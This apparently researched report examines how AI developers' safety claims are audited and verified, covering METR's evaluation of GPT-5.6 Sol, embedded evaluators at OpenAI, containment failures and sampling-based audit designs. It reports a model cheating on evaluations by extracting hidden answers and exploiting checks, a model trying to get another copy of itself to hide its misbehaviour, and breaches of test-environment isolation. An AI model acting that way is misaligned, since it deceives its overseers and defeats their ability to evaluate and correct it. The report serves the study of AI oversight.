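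OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that changed the company's mind. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task. The review using agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. The true figure could be higher, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag.

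Some of the broken tasks had hidden checks that required details missing from the instructions, so a correct solution could fail. Others had checks so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The first flaw makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error when testing whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

The audit also casts doubt on the high scores. In eight months, frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of the tasks to passing 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Lenient checks can't account for all of these, because the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. On the rest, a model that passed may have guessed what the checks required or seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test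 is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

This episode counts both against and for OpenAI. Its recommendation was wrong and lasted less than five months, but OpenAI then found the fault through a voluntary audit and disclosed it plainly. However, OpenAI chose the audit's method and reviewers, so its 30% figure remains a supplier's claim until someone else repeats the work.

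#### From 11 hours to over 270

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a tester's scoring rule. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden checks.

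| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Too far beyond the test's range to be reliable |

All three estimates come from the same model on the same tasks, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them robust. A developer could report either extreme without inventing any results, so an outsider checking such a figure needs the scoring rule and the transcripts as well as the score.

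METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This is a real but narrow confirmation. METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, made the stronger claim that the model was also below "High", the next level down. METR's post doesn't address that claim.

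OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR says their review did not lead it to change any of its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

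#### Other outside tests

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the comparison models. This agrees with OpenAI's view that the model was "slightly more misaligned" than its predecessors but not severely so. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested GPT-5.5, and the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in a simulated attack on a company network. The Future of Life Institute took these accounts of outside tests from reports by the companies that were tested.

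Some claims need less confirmation because they go against the developer's interest. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model reached the "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, and OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as "High" in both biology and cyberattacks. Such admissions usually bring extra work and restrictions, so a developer has little reason to invent them, although claiming to have built something dangerously powerful can also be good advertising. Developers usually go on to claim that their safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and that claim does deserve a check.

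### Containment and procedure

Developers test risky abilities in closed environments meant to keep the model away from real systems. In 2026, several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, learned that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not. Their belief was presumably sincere, which is a problem for anyone who relies on a supplier's honesty. An honest supplier reports what it believes, but a long record of honest reports doesn't show that it has checked the right things.

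Who discovers such a failure affects how much its disclosure should count as evidence of the developer's honesty. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers and the victim notices, much of the story will come out anyway, so the developer's disclosure is only weak evidence. Disclosure is much stronger evidence if the developer finds the problem in its own logs and nobody else could have known. A quick disclosure also counts for more than a slow one, because customers can still act on it.

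The law leaves developers to decide whether to report many safety incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires it within 72 hours. The definition mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many containment failures that hurt nobody would therefore not have to be reported under these laws. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. Anthropic has written procedures for reporting to the authorities within the legal deadlines.

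Training can also depart from a developer's stated practice without the developer noticing. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of bad intentions. METR considers it good practice not to train a model against its chain of thought, because a model punished for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. The institute's summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 lists a "CoT-supervision bug, 7.8%" under training-time monitoring. The summary doesn't explain the figure, which is presumably the share of training episodes in which an error exposed the model's reasoning to the training process.

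If that reading is right, Anthropic's monitors may have had weaker evidence about this model than they seemed to have before the error was discovered. An outside tester with access only to the finished model would have had almost no chance of finding the error, because the evidence was in the training records. Anthropic published the error, which counts in its favour. The error also shows that someone should check the claim "we don't train on the model's reasoning" against the records, even when the developer makes it sincerely.

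Employees are among the few people who can contradict a developer's account of its procedures, so it matters whether they feel free to speak. The institute's reviewers considered Meta's written whistleblower policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When staff have reason to fear speaking out, an outsider can learn very little from their silence.

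### Should disclosure raise trust?

A disclosed failure is evidence that something went wrong, but also that the developer looks for failures and reports them. A simple calculation shows how the second can outweigh the first.

Suppose every developer has an average of three serious internal failures a year. Open developers find and publish 80% of theirs, closed ones publish only 5%, and before seeing any reports you think a given developer is equally likely to be open or closed. (All these figures are invented.)

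| Failures disclosed this year | Chance that the developer is open | Expected number of undisclosed failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.6 |
| One | 63% | 1.4 |

An open developer discloses nothing in about 9% of years, compared with about 86% for a closed one. A year without disclosures therefore suggests that a developer is closed, and it probably has more hidden failures than a developer that has just disclosed one.

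The calculation assumes that all developers fail equally often. But a disclosure is also some evidence that the developer fails more often than others, and after enough serious disclosures the most likely explanation is that it is both open and careless. The calculation also assumes that the developer's disclosures are about itself. The institute lists nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 in which OpenAI described disrupting misuse of its models by others, such as foreign influence operations. These reports are valuable, but a company risks far less by publishing them than by admitting its own mistakes, so they are weaker evidence of whether it would admit those mistakes.

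METR makes a similar argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch dangerous tendencies that the company had detected and reported these incidents. METR would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

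This reasoning carries a risk, because if bad news is reassuring and good news is suspicious, no result can count against the developer's monitoring. Avoiding this requires measuring how much the monitoring catches. A tester could plant known misbehaviour in the developer's systems, as a buyer slips bad samples into a laboratory's work, and count how many cases the monitors find. If they still find nearly all of them, a fall in real incidents is good news. METR says that ruling out evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

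### How much the record can support

The record is short because the oldest promises discussed here date from 2023, and a flagship model's successor has usually arrived within months. Developers also had a large say in what outsiders checked, since they decided which testers got early access, to which version of the model, and on what terms.

Even if outside testers had confirmed 20 of a developer's safety results and contradicted none, the developer's error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the testers picked the results at random and would have caught any error.

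### Is one developer more reliable than another?

Here is how the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index compare on three of these measures, although only four of them signed the White House commitments:

| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Framework promised at Seoul | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | C |
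| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | C |
| Meta | 67% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

The best argument for distinguishing between developers is that the ratings largely agree, although the raters used different methods. Wang and colleagues answered yes-or-no questions, while the institute asked seven experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than Meta in both, and the institute's highest and lowest scores are far apart. The leaders also publish detailed results that others can try to refute. A regulator with a small budget might reasonably ask the least open developers for basic evidence first.

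The best argument against relying on the raters' agreement is that they largely read the same documents, which the companies wrote. The institute says it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. If a developer had published a false result in a convincing report, both ratings would probably have gone up. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the companies are open than that their claims are accurate.

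The institute that publishes the index has also long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several of its reviewers share those concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Mistral objected that the index penalises developers like itself that release their model weights and let customers add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral has a point about verification, because anyone can test an open model without its developer's permission. But this produces a track record only if someone does the testing and publishes the results.

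The differences among the leading developers are too small to justify checking any one of them less. In 2024 OpenAI led Anthropic by one question out of 30, and the scorers had initially disagreed about a quarter of the answers. By 2026 Anthropic led by a third of a grade. The differences within each company's record are larger. Anthropic gave up a contract to keep its limits on military use, but it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI kept the right to approve what METR wrote about its model, though it also exposed the faults in a test it had recommended.

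## How AI developers' claims are verified, and where checks could be reduced

As of December 2026, a good record is rarely a reason for checking an AI developer less. People who design audits want auditors to examine models more closely if they are more dangerous or change faster. But auditors often check less thoroughly than they would like because they are short of time or the developer limits their access.

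### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of leading developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At a higher level, the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and can be more confident in the result. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers and written reasoning, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models, staff who don't follow the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
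| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | Problems in anything it didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Any model, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
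| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, and sites visited without warning | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year, and thought the top two levels might follow in 2027 if serious investment began soon.

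The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for building a track record. An AAL-1 auditor runs its own tests on the model and mostly accepts the developer's statements without checking them. Ten clean audits of this kind would show that ten models had passed the auditor's tests, but would provide very little evidence about whether the developer reports its own results accurately. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the developer's internal tests to check whether the developer ran them as described, and can catch a developer that reports only favourable results.

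An AAL-2 auditor also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This check serves the same purpose as the identity test on glycerin. Without it, every other result might be about a different product, so no track record justifies skipping it.

Brundage and colleagues would set the frequency of checks mainly by how fast the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine a company's governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major training run, release or incident as it happened, and monitor the behaviour of deployed systems continuously and automatically. Risk, uncertainty and the level of assurance would also affect the schedule. Past results aren't among the listed factors, though an auditor could reasonably count them under uncertainty.

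Brundage and colleagues also want a certificate to become invalid automatically when the model or its safeguards change materially. The ISO switching rules restore full inspection mainly after a bad result, while this rule would restore it after a change, before anything has gone wrong. Checks on AI developers need both triggers, but Brundage and colleagues admit that nobody has agreed how large a change should count.

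### When developers want outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's report gives the companies' view. An outside assessor may confirm a developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum sees these as additions to internal testing and considers them most useful when a model is approaching a dangerous threshold or has new kinds of safeguards. It suggests that confirming selected results may be enough for a model far from any threshold.

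That is the closest the companies come to a rule for checking less, and it depends on what the model can do, regardless of who made it. This makes sense because a weak model can do less harm. But outsiders usually learn how far a model is from a threshold through the developer's own tests, so an error in those tests could remove the check that would have found it. Assessors can avoid this by rerunning the threshold tests before they agree to check less.

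Assessors commonly choose surprising or borderline results to rerun, and they will probably find more errors this way than by choosing at random. However, if they find none, they have learned little about the results they did not rerun.

The Forum also describes "holistic" reviews, in which assessors follow the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release a model, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Sampling can't shorten these reviews much, because one bad step can invalidate the conclusion.

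### Laws and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits, so annual audits are better suited to checking procedures that change slowly than to checking individual models.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CNBC (2026), one sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, had proposed IVOs in June 2025 as private groups that a government would license to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. IVOs are also a key provision of the federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government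 oversight, evaluators might come to depend on the large developers for revenue and start approving whatever they see.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

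These measures mostly address whether developers should have outside auditors and who the auditors may be. Those questions come first because a switching rule reduces inspection from a normal level, and no normal level exists yet for AI developers. The EU's rule on similar models lets a developer skip an outside evaluation if its new model resembles an old one, whether or not the developer's past claims have held up.

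Until a normal level of verification is established, evaluators get whatever they can negotiate. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in five, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames such deadlines on the companies' bargaining power. These deadlines reduce verification, but an evaluator's weak bargaining position is a worse reason for doing so than a developer's good track record.

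### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators used to test mostly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators.

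Anthropic began with evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. They will test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values, and NPR reports that they will have employee-like access. Anthropic is paying for this work, though CNBC quotes it as saying that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture has a separate deal to promote businesses' use of Anthropic's AI tools, and the two companies did not address this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

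OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed claims and models |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run at first, the company's largest using reinforcement learning |
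| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, on selected tests and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's work to a contractor's, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an outsider checking OpenAI's claims will learn more from the other three.

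#### What they may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed public terms. From early December, Transluce's staff can use at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read models' unedited reasoning, many transcripts of past training and tests, and documents arguing that models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce says its staff's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

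Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from the public version, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full text. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. That list may be as useful as the findings, because a clean report is much more informative when readers know what the assessors could not examine.

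Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are somewhat different. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

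NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the programme with the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

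Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December there were concerns that the limits on Apollo's access could prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion.

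The pilots go further than most earlier outside testing, and OpenAI could have chosen less demanding assessors. On Brundage and colleagues' scale, the pilots fall between the bottom two levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2. Transluce had six weeks, which would suit an AAL-1 audit, but its access to training transcripts and safety documents is more typical of AAL-2.

But even excellent results would not justify checking OpenAI less, because OpenAI chose or approved the tests, models and periods that the assessors are allowed to examine, and results for the others could be worse.

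#### Who pays

Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. METR was not paid for investigating the Hugging Face incident either, and relies on donations. CNBC reports that METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Even so, METR acknowledges that free use of companies' products and early access to their models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and evaluators need a developer's permission however they are funded.

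Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At the spending levels of the time, a contribution of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, $10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors so that none worked with one company for too long.

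The reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest included paying them from a central fund. However, a voluntary fund could not require AI developers to let auditors in, a power the Indian state had over plants.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

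In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

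OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the breach went beyond what their letter described, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report, whose unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

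Nobody outside the company can settle this from public statements. OpenAI named its assessors in November, as it said it would, so Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator, so an evaluator who interviews them should be less reassured by hearing no complaints. The terms of Apollo's pilot add to this problem. According to NPR, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators, with a confidential channel to the board's safety committee, would help honest employees and protect OpenAI from suspicion when it punishes a real leak.

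### The FDA's attempt to certify software makers

Between 2017 and 2022, the FDA explored whether it could assess medical software companies and then review their products less. It chose nine companies for its Software Precertification Pilot Program, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily.

Under its 2019 working model, the FDA would appraise a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether its culture was "proactive". A company that did well but had a limited track record could sell certain low-risk software without a review. A company that also had a proven record could sell some moderate-risk software without a review too. Other products would get a shorter review than usual, because the FDA would already know how the company worked. In return, companies would monitor how their software performed in real use to catch problems after it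 went on sale.

The FDA concluded in its final report, in September 2022, that it could not practically introduce this system under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. Few products had been suitable for the pilot, and the FDA could not make participants supply information that the law did not already require. The pilot therefore ended without showing whether software from precertified companies was as safe as other software.

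The pilot failed for lack of legal authority before anyone could test its safety, so it does not prove that precertification fails. Parts of its design are still worth copying. The FDA tied each exemption to the product's risk as well as the company's record, and it planned to replace some of the review with evidence from use.

American regulators have no review of AI models comparable to the FDA's, which the agency lacked the power to waive. A legislature that creates one could include in the same law the conditions for reducing it.

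### Counting claims instead of releases

The ISO rules aren't meant for products that change with every release, and they would be too slow for AI developers. If each release counted as a lot, a developer releasing every two months would need 20 to 30 months to collect the 10 to 15 accepted lots that reduced inspection usually requires. Even after 15 releases with no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad releases would be 18%.

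AI developers make many more claims than releases. If an auditor picks 59 claims at random from a large set, reruns the tests behind them and finds that all 59 hold, it can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of the set is false. One release may contain enough claims for this.

Here is how it could work for a developer that makes 400 checkable claims about a new model. (The numbers of claims are invented.)

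1. The developer gives the auditor a complete list of its claims, with the test conditions and scoring rules, before it knows which ones the auditor will check.
2. The auditor sets aside the claims that it will always check, say 60 of them.
3. It picks 59 of the other 340 at random and reruns them. If all 59 hold, it reruns only 20 randomly chosen routine claims for the next release.
4. If a routine claim turns out to be materially false, the auditor goes back to 59. If the developer changes its testing methods, the auditor treats the affected claims as new.

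The auditor would check 119 claims instead of 400 the first time, and 80 after a clean result. Sampling saves 281 checks before the developer has any record, and the good record saves only 39 more. Sampling therefore provides much of the benefit that people hope to get from trusting a developer, without requiring that trust.

Twenty reruns are enough to notice a serious decline in routine claims quickly, though not a slight one:

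| Routine claims that are false | Chance that 20 reruns find one | Average wait, with a release every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 11 months |
| 5% | 64% | 3 months |
| 10% | 88% | 2.3 months |
| 20% | 99% | 2 months |

#### Details that could spoil the result

Models don't give exactly the same answers every time, so the auditor must decide beforehand how close a rerun has to be to the reported result. If the auditor accepts only results within the range that would contain 95% of honest reruns, about three of 59 true claims will fail by chance. If the range would contain 99.9%, there is a 94% chance that all 59 pass. The wider range lets small errors through, which is acceptable for routine claims.

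Requiring a perfect score is also hard on good developers. If 1% of a developer's claims are false, it has only a 55% chance that all 59 hold. An auditor can instead check 93 claims and allow one failure, which supports the same 5% limit:

| Claims that are false | Chance that all 59 hold | Chance of at most one failure in 93 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
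| 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The auditor has to choose between these plans in advance. If it checks 59 claims and extends the sample to 93 only when it finds one failure, a developer with 5% false claims has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A rerun may also miss a false claim. If reruns catch only 80% of false claims, the auditor needs 74 clean reruns for the same limit. If the 59 claims come from only six sets of tests, each scored by a single program, rerunning them may provide little more evidence than six independent checks, so the auditor should choose claims from many sets of tests.

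Finally, a developer could pad the list with trivial claims. If 20 of its 400 claims are false and it adds 400 trivial but true ones, the chance that 59 randomly chosen claims are all true rises from 5% to 22%. The auditor should therefore decide which claims belong on the list.

### Which checks to reduce

A limit of 5% on false claims is useful only if the claims are of similar importance. In a list of 400 claims, that limit allows 20 to be false, and one of those could be the claim that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A random sample of 59 claims from the whole list would miss that one 85% of the time.

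| Kind of claim | Could a good record reduce the checks? |
|---|---|
| Scores on established tests, with unchanged methods | Yes, by checking a random sample |
| Refusal rates on standard sets of harmful requests | Yes, if the safeguards haven't changed and the harm is limited |
| Completion of routine steps before a release | Yes, by examining randomly chosen records |
| New capabilities | No, because earlier results are about different abilities |
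| Help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | No, because one false claim could do too much harm |
| Isolation of test environments | No, because developers have been sincerely wrong about it |
| Identity of the tested and deployed models | No, because every other result depends on it |

The tests behind the claims in the upper rows can be rerun, and a mistake in one of these claims is unlikely to be catastrophic. The auditor can rerun some of these tests after the release and spend the limited time before it on the claims in the lower rows. The developer should store the exact model versions, prompts and transcripts, as the syrup company keeps samples, so that the auditor can go back to unchecked claims if one is found to be false.

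Containment needs checking before each risky test as well as before a release, because a model can do harm while the developer is still training it. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but even far fewer incidents would be a strong reason to keep testing containment.

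### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Developers may object to the cost. The expensive checks are mostly ones the auditor can't reduce. A trial of whether a model helps people with dangerous laboratory work costs far more than rerunning a programming test, so cutting the number of checks from 400 to 80 would cut the bill by less than four-fifths. Sampling is still cheaper than checking everything equally, and $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit is a small sum for companies that have raised tens of billions. AAL-1 might be enough for a small developer with a weak model.

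Secrecy is a more serious objection. Rerunning tests can expose material that competitors would like to see, and some answer keys for biology tests contain dangerous information. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict conditions. Auditors can work on the developer's premises with monitored devices, or divide the sensitive material among several people. They also don't need to publish much of this material, because the public mainly needs to know how many claims the auditor checked, how it chose them, how many failed and what those failures were. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions if a developer refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

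Under the present terms, Transluce could not publish even that much about internal-only models. It also could not draw a proper random sample, because it sees only the tests that OpenAI has selected. OpenAI could fix the sampling problem in the broader assessment planned for 2027 by giving Transluce a full list of its internal alignment tests and letting Transluce choose from it.

The shortage of auditors is the hardest problem to solve quickly. New funding will help, but experienced evaluators take years to train. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident spent six days on site and had so much material that it gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that the agents' work was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

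This shortage is also the best practical reason to reduce routine checks. Software can rerun most established tests with little supervision if someone regularly plants known errors to measure how many the software catches. The few people who can judge a new biological capability or find a flaw in a test environment should not spend their four days confirming a score on a programming test.
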